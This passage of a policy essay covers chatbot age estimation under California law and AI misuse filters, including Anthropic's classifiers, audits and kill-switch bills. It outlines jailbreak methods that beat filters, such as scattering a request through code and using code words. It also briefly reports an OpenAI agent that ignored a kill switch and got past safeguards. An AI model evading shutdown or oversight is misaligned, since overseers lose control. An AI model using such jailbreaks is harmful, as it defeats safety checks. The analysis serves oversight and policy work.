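| User's real age | Mistake | Limit at 18 | Limit at 21 |
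|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Treated as an adult | 5% | 0.4% |
| 17 | Treated as an adult | 37% | 9% |
| 19 | Treated as a minor | 37% | 75% |
| 25 | Treated as a minor | 1% | 9% |

The higher limit restricts most 17-year-olds, but also three-quarters of 19-year-olds. A better system would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but no choice of limit can remove the trade-off. Adults can get the restrictions lifted by proving their age, usually with a photograph or an identity document. Those who don't want to give a chatbot company either one must accept the restrictions or stop using the product. Estimating age from behaviour spares most users this choice, but it requires the company to analyse how they use the product.

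SB 1119 instead relies mainly on an age signal created by a 2025 California law. Parents will be able to enter a child's age when they set up a phone or computer, and from 2027 the operating system or app store will send app developers the user's age group without identifying the user. The Chamber of Commerce welcomed this because companies would not have to build a new way to estimate age. The signal will be wrong if a parent enters the wrong age, however, and it may be wrong if a child borrows an adult's phone. If there is no signal, the company must use the age rules in a 2024 state law on addictive feeds.

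A company can also avoid determining users' ages by giving everyone the protections for children. It could then lift the default time limits only for people it actually knows to be adults. This might suit a small companion app, but OpenAI seems unlikely to limit office workers to two hours of ChatGPT a day.

When Newsom signed the new laws, he said that children in Australia were finding ways around its ban on social media for under-16s, and that California was right to regulate features instead. His criticism of age limits also applies to Character.AI's ban, and partly to SB 1119, because a child who passes as an adult loses the law's protection unless the company protects all users.

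Deployment has only slightly narrowed the dispute over age estimation. OpenAI's system shows that a company can estimate age from behaviour in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but not how many 17-year-olds the system misses or how many young adults it restricts. To measure these errors, researchers would need a large group of users whose real ages they knew. California's legislators could act without this evidence because their law does not depend on behavioural estimates.

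### What a tester can check

Outsiders can easily check many of these protections by posing as users. A tester can open an account as a 13-year-old, type a scripted statement of distress and record whether the chatbot shows a crisis line. The tester can use the same script on every company's product and repeat it after each update. Castanet's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* mentions research by a watchdog group in which chatbots gave children dangerous advice about drugs, alcohol and eating disorders. A company that claims to block such advice would have difficulty dismissing a saved conversation that contains it.

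Scripted tests don't reliably show how a chatbot treats people who reveal their distress gradually. Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations are particularly challenging, although it estimates that its newer models are over 95 percent reliable in them. Checking that estimate would take a tester a long time. Age estimation is even harder to test, because an adult who pretends to be a teenager may not use the account as a real teenager would.

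Scripted tests also can't show what a company does after its system flags a user. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted the police. It discovered only after the attack that she had opened another account.

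California's laws will make some of this information available, mostly to officials. SB 1119 lets the state attorney general obtain an audit report if there is cause, but the report stays confidential. The annual reports under SB 243 will be public, but the only figure they must include is how many times a company referred users to a crisis service. An early version of SB 243 would also have required a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Under the final law, a company could report more referrals because its detector improved, because it gained users, or because it started showing the hotline number to people who mentioned only a bad day.

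## Misuse filters and the limits of what outsiders can see

Several developers now run misuse filters, but people outside the companies know little about how well most of them work. A tester can check in minutes whether a chatbot shows a crisis line to a teenager in distress, but checking whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon takes far longer. A determined attacker may spend weeks looking for a way past the safeguards, and a tester who gets past them needs expert knowledge to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

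Anthropic has described its own filters in two technical papers. The company has an interest in the results, but the papers report failures as well as successes.

### How the filter works

Anthropic's filter consists of smaller AI models, called classifiers, that read the main model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the first version. Researchers listed permitted and forbidden topics in plain English. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A model without the usual safety training then wrote sample requests and answers on each topic. The researchers had some of these translated, reworded or disguised with known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers to tell harmful samples from harmless ones.

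One classifier checks the user's request. As the model writes its answer, a second classifier estimates after every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer.

In automated tests, a model with the filter refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without it. Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every forbidden question. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours. But the early version refused many more harmless requests than the version whose drawbacks Sharma and colleagues reported. The best evidence that the filter is secure therefore comes from a different system than the best evidence that its drawbacks are small.

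Later tests found serious weaknesses in the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a long piece of computer code. Others told the model to answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The second classifier did not have access to the request, so it could not decode the words. Testers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question, spending an average of 27 hours on each jailbreak.

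Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. That is about half the rate, but at the old rate testers would have found only about four in the same number of attempts, so the difference could easily be luck.

Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one method of disguise and to 32 percent with another. That loss might seriously hinder an attacker who needs reliable help with a long project, at least until someone finds a better disguise.

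### Computing costs and wrong refusals

The first filter added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. The classifier that reads requests and answers together needed about 50 percent more computing than that filter, so Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front of it to check all traffic and pass on only the most suspicious tenth. The lighter classifier needs about a third as much computing as the one behind it, so the pair needs roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the heavier one on everything.

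The largest further saving came from a linear probe, which needs almost no extra computing because it reuses numbers that the main model already calculates while writing its answer. The probe estimates the probability of harm as σ(w·ψ + b), where ψ is the list of those numbers, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system uses less than a fortieth of the computing power of their classifier for whole exchanges. That classifier used about 50 percent more than the 2025 filter, which added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. The final system would therefore add about 0.9 percent. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different models, but the extra computing no longer looks like a good reason for a large developer to do without a filter.

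Wrong refusals have fallen too. The first filter refused an additional 0.38 percent of live traffic, or 3,800 in every million requests. The final system flagged 0.05 percent, or 500 in a million. Most of those flags are probably still mistakes. If ten requests in a million came from people seeking a weapon, at least 490 of the 500 flagged requests would be innocent.

An average like this doesn't show which users are most affected. The 2025 filter wrongly refused 26 percent of a set of hard chemistry questions. A chemist runs into the filter every day, while an office worker may never notice it. According to thezvi, Amodei lists very aggressive filtering of biology requests among the sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. This is a little hard to reconcile with the company's statement that the burden was reasonable, although a burden can be reasonable for Anthropic and still drive away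 biologists.

Filters can also bring in revenue by letting a company sell a model it would otherwise restrict. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation because of its hacking ability, while Fable 5 has broader filters and is on general sale. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to build those filters, and a competitor with an equally dangerous model would have the same reason even if regulators didn't require them.

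### Which other developers could copy it

A developer that runs its own model on its own computers could probably build a similar filter. Anthropic has published the general method, although it withheld some details for security. A company that builds products on somebody else's model would have more trouble because it usually can't see the internal numbers that the probe needs.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, points out that classifiers add delay, use memory that a cheap smartphone may not have, and need retraining as people's requests change. A small developer might be able to afford 1 percent more computing but not a team to keep testing and repairing the filter.

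Developers that publish their models' weights need a safeguard that is part of the model itself, because users can remove a separate filter.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi's training

Moonshot, a Beijing company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking material had gotten into the text used midway through training and the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. Moonshot removed it from both and kept the general programming material.

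These precautions had only a modest effect. The released model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without them, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The released model failed twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor.

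General programming skill probably explains much of what remained, since being good at software also helps a model find ways to break it. The method might work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge overlaps less with what most customers pay for, but the Kimi result doesn't show that.

Any developer that controls its training data could do what Moonshot did, so the measure is feasible, unlike a filter on published weights. It has to happen before or during training, so a mandate could apply only to future models. Someone with the published weights could also restore some of the lost ability by training the model on hacking exercises. That takes more skill than switching off a filter, but much less than building a model from scratch.

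Moonshot said its aim was not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so if a competitor's model gets better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model and still meet it.

The week before the announcement, China had proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot must have changed its training well before then, so the draft rules can't have prompted the decision unless the company knew they were coming. The rules may still have influenced how prominently Moonshot announced the change.

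*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Any developer can do that, but the tests help only if the company is prepared to act on a bad result.

### What an outsider would need to know

Suppose the legislator at the hearing wants to use one developer's filter as evidence against the other four. The legislator needs to know whether the filter is present, whether it works, and whether it would work for a different model. Observability is the extent to which somebody outside the company can find out. It differs between the two measures:

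| | Filter on a model that the company runs | Removal of material from a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Is it present? | Testers can send requests, but must try each product separately | Outsiders depend on the company's word, since the training data is private |
| Does it work? | Testers can look for ways past it, but cannot count the attacks it misses | Anyone can test the model, but not the unreleased version trained with the material |
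| Would it work for a different model? | Some parts need new training for each model | The developer must repeat the removal for each new model |

Publishing weights makes it easier to see what a model can do. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined an earlier model, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to NIST, the US standards agency. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. But outsiders who test K3.1 Pro can't check how much removing training material achieved, because they would also need the version that scored 90.5 percent.

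### Is the filter running?

Even the company may not know when its misuse filters are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the filters, to April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 contractors rated the company's models or talked to them to produce training data. A setting meant for internal use turned off the filters on all this traffic. It also turned off the log that would have recorded suspicious requests, so nobody noticed the gap.

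Anthropic later had another of its models search the conversations. It flagged 1,197, all but 62 of them from the company's own teams or from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap very probably caused no harm, but that it makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. It corrected its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

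For eleven months, Anthropic was an example of a company that filtered its customers' requests but not all uses of its models. If the legislator wanted a rule covering all uses, the evidence that any company could comply was weaker than it looked. The wrong setting does not make filters less feasible, since it is easy to fix.

A company could also truthfully say that it had installed a filter even if some requests never reached that filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested text-only classifiers on requests sent as images. Two of them blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones, because no part of the images reached them. Both worked normally on typed requests.

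A dispute in the fall of 2026 over chatbots' election answers shows how hard this is to settle from outside. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that the testers had sent some questions through its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, and that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit said it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

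If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards were either missing from the website too or did little for these questions, and an outsider can't tell which. The same uncertainty affects a misuse filter, although bioweapons are a different problem from wrong polling hours. Outside software reaches Claude through the developer interface every day. Researchers have known about this difficulty for years. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections threaten to keep voters from polls* (2024) noted that an earlier test through developer interfaces did not exactly match what people see on their phones. Anthropic said then that it would soon add a feature to give voters accurate information.

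### Does it work?

The attacks a filter misses matter most and are the hardest to count, because an attacker who gets an answer will keep quiet, while a scientist whose harmless question gets blocked can complain. An AP story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such reports include only the attempts the company detected. A high count could mean that the filter catches a large share of attacks or that many people are attacking it.

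Paid testing gives a better idea. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that no such attack exists. Under a standard statistical rule, something that has not happened in *n* tries could still have a true rate as high as 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). A universal jailbreak might therefore still turn up as often as once every 570 hours or so, which ten people working full time would reach in about a week and a half. More skilled attackers might need less time. An earlier version also withstood the paid testers, but experts outside the programme then beat it with considerable effort and automated tools.

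An absence of disasters proves even less, because the model may not yet be capable of causing one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reached this conclusion about a related danger, that a model might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the report's public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

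The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's embedded evaluators, but it was done on older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much broader access to data for a second review, in November, and questioned one of the company's conclusions about whether its models were speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so they can't show exactly how much the extra access mattered, but an outsider with only the published report would have had little basis for the finding about the threshold.

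Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so readers have to trust METR. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Misuse filters raise a similar problem, because a full account of how testers got past one would help attackers.

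Evaluators are also losing one way to check a model from the inside. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their behaviour.

### Would it work for a different model?

Results can vary a lot even among one company's models. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models both toxin and harmless biological sequences and recorded how often each model refused to engage.

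| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Opus 4.8 did much better than Sonnet 5 at telling the two groups apart. Haiku 4.5 is a smaller model, so Anthropic may have given it lighter safeguards on purpose. A refusal doesn't prove that a model recognized a toxin, since the model may avoid the whole subject. The measured detection rate changes about tenfold depending on whether refusals count as correct detections.

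Anthropic's probe has to learn new values of w and b for each model, because the internal numbers mean different things in different models. A competitor can use the same method but can't assume it will perform as it did in Anthropic's tests. The EPA faced the same problem with lime kilns, where test results from some plants did not establish what others could achieve.

A filter that is good enough for one model may also be inadequate for the next. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which had by then been running misuse filters for a year and a half, would hold back new frontier models from general release until those filters improved. Delaying a product is expensive, so this is fairly strong evidence that the company doubts its filters are adequate for the new models. The legislator could reasonably tell the other four developers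 that a filter is possible, but not that Anthropic's filter would make their next model safe.

### Why rules ask for information instead of results

NHTSA can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it, but no regulator can run an equally simple test on a misuse filter. Laws on frontier AI therefore mostly require disclosure, audits or access to companies' systems.

There is a good argument for requiring companies to report what they do and what went wrong. Reporting leaves room for better methods and gives legislators the facts they would need for a stricter rule later. A fixed test would soon lose its value, because companies would train their filters to pass it and attackers would look for weaknesses it did not cover. Requiring a particular design could be worse. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's filter into law in 2025, every company would have had to install separate classifiers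 for requests and answers. Within a year, Anthropic had found that this design was more expensive and easier to get past than its replacement.

The objection to such rules is that a company can meet them with a long, careful document whether or not its filter works. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, so he knows better than most people how much such a report can leave out. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the companies aren't nearly careful enough and that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. The blogger adds that people determined to get around rules will always find a way.

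Companies also decide what to measure in their documents. One Anthropic threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people develop new biological weapons. The Next Web reports that it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and that the company thinks its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a law that only required companies to follow their own thresholds would have allowed the change.

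Legislators who ask companies directly don't always get answers either. After AI models broke into outside systems during tests, Representative Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone involved had noticed unusual activity before July 23. In a second letter, he complained that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

The paperwork objection is strongest when nobody can compare the document with the system it describes. It is weaker when auditors have inside access, though they need enough people to do the work. Security specialist Jacob Krell said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Technology may eventually let auditors confirm a company's claims without seeing its secrets, but *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes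 verification without direct access as an open problem.

Disclosure has still informed the public, which knows about the 133 million unfiltered exchanges because Anthropic described them in its own risk report. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable. Competitors may have had no such failures, or they may not have looked for them. A company that voluntarily reports its mistakes looks worse than one that keeps quiet, which is a good reason to require every company to report them.

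A law could also require results where they are easy to check. It is much easier to check whether a filter is running than whether an expert could get past it. If Anthropic had sent one forbidden test request a week through each of its systems, it would probably have discovered the contractor gap within days. An auditor with access could do the same. To test whether experts can get past a filter, a law could require companies to pay independent testers for a set number of hours and publish how many serious vulnerabilities the testers found. Someone else would have to choose the testers, because companies might pick weak ones.

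### Bills on filters and kill switches

None of the main American laws and bills on frontier models appears to require a misuse filter. The closest mandate is California's crisis protocol for companion chatbots, which deals with a different danger. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models gives filtering of training data, requests and answers as examples of safeguards a company may choose. The European Commission could still order a particular provider to reduce a risk, which might in practice mean installing a filter.

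Politicians have shown more interest in shutting models down, as in California's vetoed SB 1047 and Newsom's September 2026 order. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Congress is working on a proposal to require kill switches for the most powerful models.

Developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, as Anthropic did when the government made it suspend its most advanced models in June 2026. Stopping a model that is already doing something harmful may be harder. Tom's Hardware describes an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before staff stopped it manually. A regulator who watched a company switch off a model that was behaving normally might learn little about how the switch would work in an emergency. If the developer had published the model's weights, the switch would work only on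 the developer's own copies.
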